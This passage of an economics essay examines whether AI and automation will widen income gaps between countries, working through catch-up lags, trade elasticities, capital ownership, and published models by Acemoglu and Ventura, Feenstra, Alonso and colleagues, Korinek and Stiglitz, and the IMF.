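In the pessimistic case, new ideas are easier to understand than to use, and they help only those who can pay for the equipment. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's population but only 0.6% of its data center capacity, according to the World Bank, and about 900 million people there are offline. Roy (2026), in *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality*, reports the Bank's warning that without electricity, internet access, data systems, skills and strong institutions, automation and advanced models may widen global gaps.

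A small extension of proportional catch-up combines the two cases. Suppose it takes a follower x years on average to learn an idea, and another y years to install what it needs to use the idea. If each step works like proportional catch-up, the follower's long-run relative level is

a = 1 / ((1 + gx)(1 + gy))

If AI made learning instantaneous, x would be zero and a would rise by a factor of 1 + gx. The benefit therefore depends on how much of the delay came from learning in the first place. With a leader that grows at 20% a year and a total delay of 20 years, the results are:

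| Years to learn | Years to install | Relative level | Relative level if learning took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

A perfect teacher multiplies the follower's level of technology relative to the leader's by only 1.4 in the bottom row, compared with 4.6 in the top row. AI could also shorten installation, for example by designing simpler factories, but a factory still has to be built and connected to a power supply.

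The split between learning and installing surely differs by field. Software needs little installation beyond computers, and the short lag of open-weight models and the Firefox example support the optimistic case for it. Installation probably takes much longer for drugs, batteries and power grids, where the World Bank's evidence on infrastructure supports the pessimistic case.

History also gives some support to the pessimistic case. Comin and Mestieri found that technologies now reach poor countries only a few years after rich ones, but that poor countries use them much less. Hearing about an idea has therefore not been the main obstacle for some time. But low use could reflect a shortage of skilled people as well as machines, and if the shortage of skills matters more, AI could make more difference than the history suggests.

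## How trade and capital flows change the outcome

A country that never learns to make the leader's batteries can still buy them. It has to export something to pay for them, and the price it gets depends on how plentiful each country's goods are. Its savers can also own shares in the battery company. Trade and share ownership both change incomes without moving ideas across the border, so incomes may diverge more slowly than technology.

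### When the leader's goods get cheaper

Suppose the leader sells only chips and the follower only coffee. If the leader's output grows faster, chips become plentiful relative to coffee and their relative price falls. The size of the fall depends on ε, which from here on is the elasticity of substitution between the two countries' goods. When the ratio of chips to coffee rises by 1%, the relative price of chips falls by 1/ε percent. Income is output times price, so

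relative income = (relative output)^((ε−1)/ε)

If the leader's output grows at 6% a year and the follower's at 2%, output growth differs by four percentage points. The gap in income growth also depends on ε, the elasticity of substitution between the two countries' goods. If ε is 2, the relative price of the leader's good falls by 2% a year, which reduces the income gap to two points. If ε is 5, the price falls by only 0.8% a year and the income gap is 3.2 points. At ε = 1, the price falls as fast as relative output rises, so the income ratio stays constant. If ε is below 1, the price falls faster than relative output rises, so the leader becomes poorer relative to the follower.

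For ε above 1, the gap narrows mainly because the follower gains. The leader's goods eventually make up nearly all of world output, so the leader buys mostly its own goods and its income grows at almost 6%. At ε = 2, the follower's income grows at 4%, twice as fast as its output, because a sack of coffee buys more chips every year. If nobody restricts chip exports, the follower can also use more chips for research than its output growth would suggest.

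These figures compare incomes at world prices, however, and people spend much of their money on things that don't cross borders. If the leader's technology also makes its haircuts and houses cheaper, its people gain from that at home, and the follower's people don't. The last column below compares what incomes can buy when traded goods account for 30% of spending:

| ε | Gap in output growth | Gap in income growth at world prices | Gap in the growth of what incomes can buy |
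|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 points | 0 | 2.8 points |
| 2 | 4 points | 2 points | 3.4 points |
| 5 | 4 points | 3.2 points | 3.8 points |
| Perfect substitutes | 4 points | 4 points | 4 points |

At ε = 2, trade slows the divergence in incomes but doesn't end it. After 50 years, an income ratio that started at 4 to 1 would be about 11 to 1 at world prices and 22 to 1 in purchasing power, compared with 30 to 1 if relative prices didn't change.

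### A shared growth rate without shared ideas

In that example, output grows at a given rate however low its price falls. In *The World Income Distribution*, Acemoglu and Ventura (2002) let investors respond to the price. They reach the much stronger result that all countries end up growing at the same rate, even though technology doesn't spread between countries and nobody invests abroad.

Capital is the only input in the basic model, and an extra machine always adds as much output as the one before. A closed country would therefore grow forever at a rate that depends on its own saving and policies. Once countries trade, each sells its own set of products. A country that adds machines faster than the rest of the world has to sell more of the same products, so its export prices fall. Its machines then earn less, and investment slows until the country grows as fast as everyone else.

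In the model, a country's capital grows at a rate of

q p^m − ρ

where p is the price of its exports relative to its imports, and m is the share of spending that goes to traded goods. The other two terms reflect how much investment the country's policies allow it to get out of its output (q) and the fraction of their wealth that people consume each year (ρ).

Suppose ρ is 2% and the typical country has a q of 4% and a p of 1, so the world grows at 2%. A small country with better policies has a q of 5%, and without trade it would grow at 3% forever. With trade and an m of 0.3, its growth returns to 2% once its export prices have fallen to 48% of the typical level. If ε is 2.6, its income at world prices is by then about 3.3 times that of the typical country, and it stays at that multiple because both countries now grow at 2%.

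Any amount of trade is enough for this, but less trade widens the level gap. If m were 0.1 instead of 0.3, export prices would have to fall much further to discourage investment, and the same country would end up 36 times as rich as the typical one.

The adjustment is also slow. With Acemoglu and Ventura's preferred numbers, a country closes about 1.1% of the distance to its long-run relative income each year, so half the adjustment takes around 60 years. Estimates from real countries are closer to 2% a year. Acemoglu and Ventura suggest that falling export prices may work alongside technological catch-up and ordinary diminishing returns to capital, either of which would speed up the adjustment.

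Acemoglu and Ventura's evidence for falling prices comes from 79 countries between 1965 and 1985. Export prices did no worse in fast-growing countries than in slow-growing ones, but that comparison mixes growth from adding machines, which should lower a country's export prices, with growth from better technology, which could raise them. To isolate growth from adding machines, they used the part of growth that a country's low initial income predicts, given its schooling and health. Each extra percentage point of that growth went with a fall of about 0.6 percentage points a year in export prices relative to import prices.

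The ε of 2.6 comes from this estimate, which is imprecise. Its conventional 95% range implies an ε between about 1.9 and about 14. Across that range, an output gap of four points would become an income gap of 1.9 to 3.7 points at world prices. Acemoglu and Ventura call for caution because the number of countries is small.

### When productivity gaps keep widening

Countries in Acemoglu and Ventura's model can have very different technologies, but these differences stay fixed. This limits the model's use here, since a leader with automated research might keep pulling ahead.

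Suppose the leader's export output per machine grows by an extra 1% a year. The export price can then fall by 1% a year without reducing revenue per machine, so investors have no reason to slow down. With ε at 2.6, a 1% annual fall in price raises the quantity sold by 2.6% a year and revenue by 1.6%. The leader's income therefore grows 1.6 percentage points a year faster than other countries' incomes for as long as the productivity gap keeps widening. The income gap grows faster than the productivity gap because better machines attract more investment.

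New products weaken the mechanism further. In the model, a country's long-run relative income is proportional to the number of products it can make. If the leader's number of products grows four percentage points faster a year, so does its income. Its prices don't fall, because it never has to sell more of the same product.

In an extended version of their model, Acemoglu and Ventura let countries choose how many products to make. Each product line takes one worker to run. Wages rise as a country gets richer, so new product lines become more expensive and the number of products doesn't grow with the capital stock. Automation could change this, because if machines could set up and run new product lines, the cost of a new line would no longer have to rise with wages. If the number of products then grew in proportion to income, export prices wouldn't fall and countries' growth rates could diverge.

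Acemoglu and Ventura say that their results also hold in some models where growth comes from research. If falling export prices make research less profitable, companies may do less of it, and the productivity gap may stop widening by itself. For automated research, this probably depends on where the leader gets its chips. Imported chips become harder to afford as the leader's export prices fall. But if the leader makes its own, they get cheaper along with its other products, so falling prices do little to slow its research.

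In *Trade and uneven growth*, Feenstra (1996) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Acemoglu and Ventura. In many models where trade makes growth rates converge, knowledge also spreads between countries, and Feenstra argues that this spread causes the convergence. Without it, trade in goods can make growth rates diverge. The working-paper version considers a large and a small country that develop new intermediate inputs, and neither learns from the other's research. The large country would develop them faster even without trade. When the two start to trade final goods, the small country's product development slows permanently, while the large country's speeds up only temporarily.

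The two results are compatible because the countries grow in different ways. Acemoglu and Ventura's countries add machines that make a fixed range of products, whereas Feenstra's develop new products and learn from this how to develop more. Automated research looks more like the second kind of growth, so if ideas don't spread between countries, falling export prices are a weak reason to expect a shared growth rate. Growth rates can still converge without that spread, however. *Trade and Growth Revisited* (Muendler, 2001) shows this in a model with learning by doing, where convergence is possible even when the less developed region specializes in slow-growing industries.

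### Owning a share of the leader's machines

Trade in assets gives followers another way to match the leader's income growth, even if they never use a foreign idea. Suppose a follower's savers own 5% of the leader's capital, and capital earns 40% of the leader's income. The follower then receives 2% of the leader's output. If its own output grows at 2% and the leader's at 6%, this foreign income eventually exceeds its domestic income. The follower's total income growth then approaches 6%, and its income settles at about 2% of the leader's.

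Ownership can therefore do for incomes what the spillover share does for technology. A stake also becomes more valuable if automation raises capital's share of income. If capital earned 80% of the leader's income, the same 5% stake would bring in twice as much.

To keep its 5%, though, the follower has to reinvest enough of its returns to match the growth of the leader's capital stock. If it spends all its returns, its stake shrinks toward zero as a share of the total. It also has to acquire the stake first, and a poor country has little to invest. In practice, much less capital moves between countries than models with free capital markets predict. Acemoglu's *Advanced Growth Lectures 15 and 17* lists this among the field's puzzles, along with Robert Lucas's question of why capital doesn't flow from rich to poor countries.

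### Models of AI in several economies

Three published models apply these mechanisms to AI or automation, but none includes research that produces new ideas. In *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020) study robots, defined as any machine, including AI, that can replace workers. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) ask when automation makes poorer countries worse off in absolute terms in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*. In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) run scenarios in the International Monetary Fund's large model of the world economy.

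| | Alonso and colleagues | Korinek and Stiglitz | Cerutti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economies | An advanced and a developing region, with an income ratio of 15 to 1 | A country that exports labor-intensive goods, and the advanced economies that buy them | Eight country groups |
| Change in technology | Robots become twice as productive | Capital takes over part of labor's role in production | Productivity rises over ten years, by 4.3% in the United States in the high scenario |
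| Spread of technology | Both regions get it at once | The whole world has one production function | Each group gets a set fraction of a benchmark gain |
| Capital flows | Free, with a closed variant | None | Countries can lend and borrow, but nobody owns foreign firms |

#### Robots go where wages are high

In Alonso and colleagues' model, both regions have the same robots available, but the advanced region gains more from using them because its wages are higher, so each worker replaced saves more money. If the elasticity of substitution between robots and workers is 3, the number of robots per worker rises with the cube of the wage. With the paper's numbers, the advanced region starts with roughly 2,800 times as many robots per worker as the developing one.

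Doubling robot productivity then raises output in the advanced region by 39% in the long run. Solving the model's equations for the developing region gives a gain of only about 0.15%, because that region has so few robots to improve. The income ratio between the regions rises from 15 to about 21 and stays there, so this "great divergence" is a gap in income levels rather than growth rates. At an elasticity of 1, both regions would gain equally.

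The elasticity therefore matters a great deal, but the evidence for its value is rough. Across 43 countries, a 1% higher manufacturing wage was associated with about 1.65% more robots per worker. Alonso and colleagues take this and similar comparisons to suggest an elasticity between 1.5 and 3, but they don't claim to have estimated it rigorously. The effect is also smaller if robots can replace only unskilled workers, in which case the advanced region's gain falls from 39% to 23%.

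The result concerns levels rather than growth rates partly because robots' productivity only doubles. In the version with one kind of worker and an elasticity of 3, robots' share of the combined pay of robots and workers rises with the square of their productivity. In the advanced region, this share goes from 6% to 25% when productivity doubles, and it would reach 100% if productivity rose slightly more than fourfold. Beyond that point, the supply of workers no longer limits production, and the region can grow forever by building more robots. The developing region, on its own, would need a 55-fold improvement to get there.

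Between those two thresholds, the two regions' output grows at different rates indefinitely, even though they have the same robots. Instant diffusion therefore doesn't guarantee a shared growth rate. The developing region lacks the productivity that makes wages high and robots worth buying. If skilled workers are always necessary, as in the version with two kinds of worker, their fixed number limits both regions, and the effect is again on the level of output, not its growth rate.

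#### Capital flows uphill

More productive robots also raise the return on investment in the advanced region, so savers in the developing region send their money there. At an elasticity of 3, the developing region's capital stock shrinks for a long time, and its output and wages fall at first. The people who own the foreign assets do better. In the long run, the region consumes more than it produces because it earns interest from abroad.

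If the developing region closes its borders to capital, it avoids most of the early losses but gives up nearly all the long-run gain in consumption. Its policymakers would have to choose between protecting workers now and earning foreign income later, and that income would go to savers, who may not be the same people as the workers who lost.

The distinction between output and consumption matters even more past the fourfold threshold. With free capital flows, households in both regions earn the same return on their savings, so in the model they choose the same growth rate of consumption even as their regions' output diverges. As with the 5% stake, their levels of consumption could still be very far apart.

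#### When machines make what the follower sells

In the chips and coffee example, the leader's progress raised the price of the follower's exports. Automation can lower it. Alonso and colleagues add a second good that takes more unskilled labor to make, and the developing region specializes in it. Robots replace unskilled workers, so this good becomes cheaper. If robots and unskilled workers are close enough substitutes, the developing region's output can fall permanently, in absolute terms as well as relative to the advanced region's.

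Korinek and Stiglitz show the same risk in a simpler model. In it, the world produces output from capital and labor, with weights of α and 1−α, and the developing country has only labor to sell. Automation raises α, which makes the world richer by easing the shortage of labor but reduces labor's share of output.

Which effect is larger depends on how much capital the world has per worker. If α rises from 0.33 to 0.38 when capital per worker is twice the minimum at which automation is profitable, world output rises by 3.5% but the developing country's income falls by about 4%. At ten times the minimum, the same increase in α raises world output by 12% and the country's income by about 4%. The country gains only if capital per worker is above about 4.5 times the minimum.

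Korinek and Stiglitz add that investors will respond to automation by accumulating more capital, which helps workers. If capital and labor are the only inputs and the long-run interest rate doesn't change, workers must end up better off. But if production also needs something scarce, such as land or natural resources, its owners can gain more than the economy as a whole does, leaving workers worse off even in the long run. AI may also reduce world demand for the scarce resource, which would hurt countries that depend on exporting it.

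These effects are again on levels. The developing country's share of world income is proportional to labor's share, 1−α, so each step of automation lowers it once. The country's relative income falls toward zero only if automation keeps shrinking labor's share indefinitely.

The value of ε is therefore hard to infer from past trade. Estimates from 1965 to 1985 cover countries whose exports differed partly because their workers and machines were good at different things. If the leader's machines can make whatever the follower sells, the two countries' goods become closer substitutes, ε rises, and trade protects the follower's income less. A follower that exports coffee may lose less of this protection than one that exports textiles.

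#### The IMF's ten-year simulations

Cerutti and colleagues' model gives the most detailed numbers. They scale the productivity gain in each country group by the share of its jobs that AI can affect and by an index of preparedness, which covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. The index is 0.77 for the United States and about 0.35 for low-income countries. After ten years, AI has raised output by these amounts:

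| Country group | High scenario | Low scenario |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies in Asia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Rest of the world | 2.2% | 0.7% |

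The gain in the United States is twice that in low-income countries, but both are small. In the high scenario, an income ratio of 15 between them would rise to about 15.4, compared with 21 in Alonso and colleagues' model. The difference comes mostly from the size of the assumed shock and from how easily machines replace workers, since Cerutti and colleagues don't model replacement.

Capital also flows in a different direction, with rich countries on balance lending more to the rest of the world or borrowing less from it. In every country group, AI raises productivity more in services that rarely cross borders, such as education and health care, than in traded goods and services on average, and these services gain most in rich countries. This makes rich countries' services cheaper and lowers the real value of their currencies, which helps their exports. Their current accounts therefore improve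 slightly, despite higher investment. In Alonso and colleagues' model, by contrast, the advanced region borrows from the developing one. The two results suggest that capital could move either way, depending on whether AI mainly creates demand for new machines or makes existing services more productive.

Trade also does a lot to spread the gains in this model. The elasticity of substitution between regions' goods is 1.5 for most products but only 0.6 for the most AI-intensive ones, such as computers, telecommunications and finance. By the formula for relative income, a country that sold only these AI-intensive products would lose relative income by producing more of them. Cerutti and colleagues chose the low value because buyers of specialized inputs can't easily switch suppliers in the short run. Over several decades they presumably could, so 0.6 is a poor estimate of the long-run elasticity.

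Early data are consistent with the direction of these results. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, a 2025 Bank for International Settlements study of 16 industries in 56 economies, concludes that generative AI is likely to raise growth more in advanced economies than in emerging ones in the short run. That difference could be the start of a lasting divergence or only a level effect.

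### Diffusion as an assumption

None of the three AI models can show how fast ideas must spread, because each assumes how fast they do. Alonso and colleagues double robot productivity in both regions at the same time. Adding a 20-year lag for the developing region would change the transition but not the long-run outcome, since that region would eventually get the same doubling. A lag creates a permanent gap only if the leading region's technology keeps improving.

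Cerutti and colleagues come closest to varying diffusion. In one scenario, low-income countries and emerging economies other than China get only half the productivity gain they would have with full access to AI. Their output after ten years is about one percentage point lower on average, and the United States gains more than three times as much as low-income countries. In another scenario, these countries become as well prepared for AI as the best in their group, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

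Over long periods, the scenario of halved gains differs greatly from a spillover share of one half. A follower whose firms can use half of the leader's ideas always has at least half of the leader's technology, however fast the leader grows, but one that gets half of the leader's percentage gains falls further behind every year. If the leader grows at 20% and the follower at 10%, the ratio between them rises 2.7-fold in ten years and more than sevenfold in 20. Over a single decade of small gains, the two assumptions produce nearly the same results, so the IMF simulations give no reason to prefer either one.

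*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* includes continuing diffusion, but it assumes proportional catch-up, which guarantees that other countries share the growth rate of a steadily growing leader. Acemoglu and Ventura avoid assumptions about diffusion but hold technology gaps constant, which also rules out the case where diffusion is too slow.
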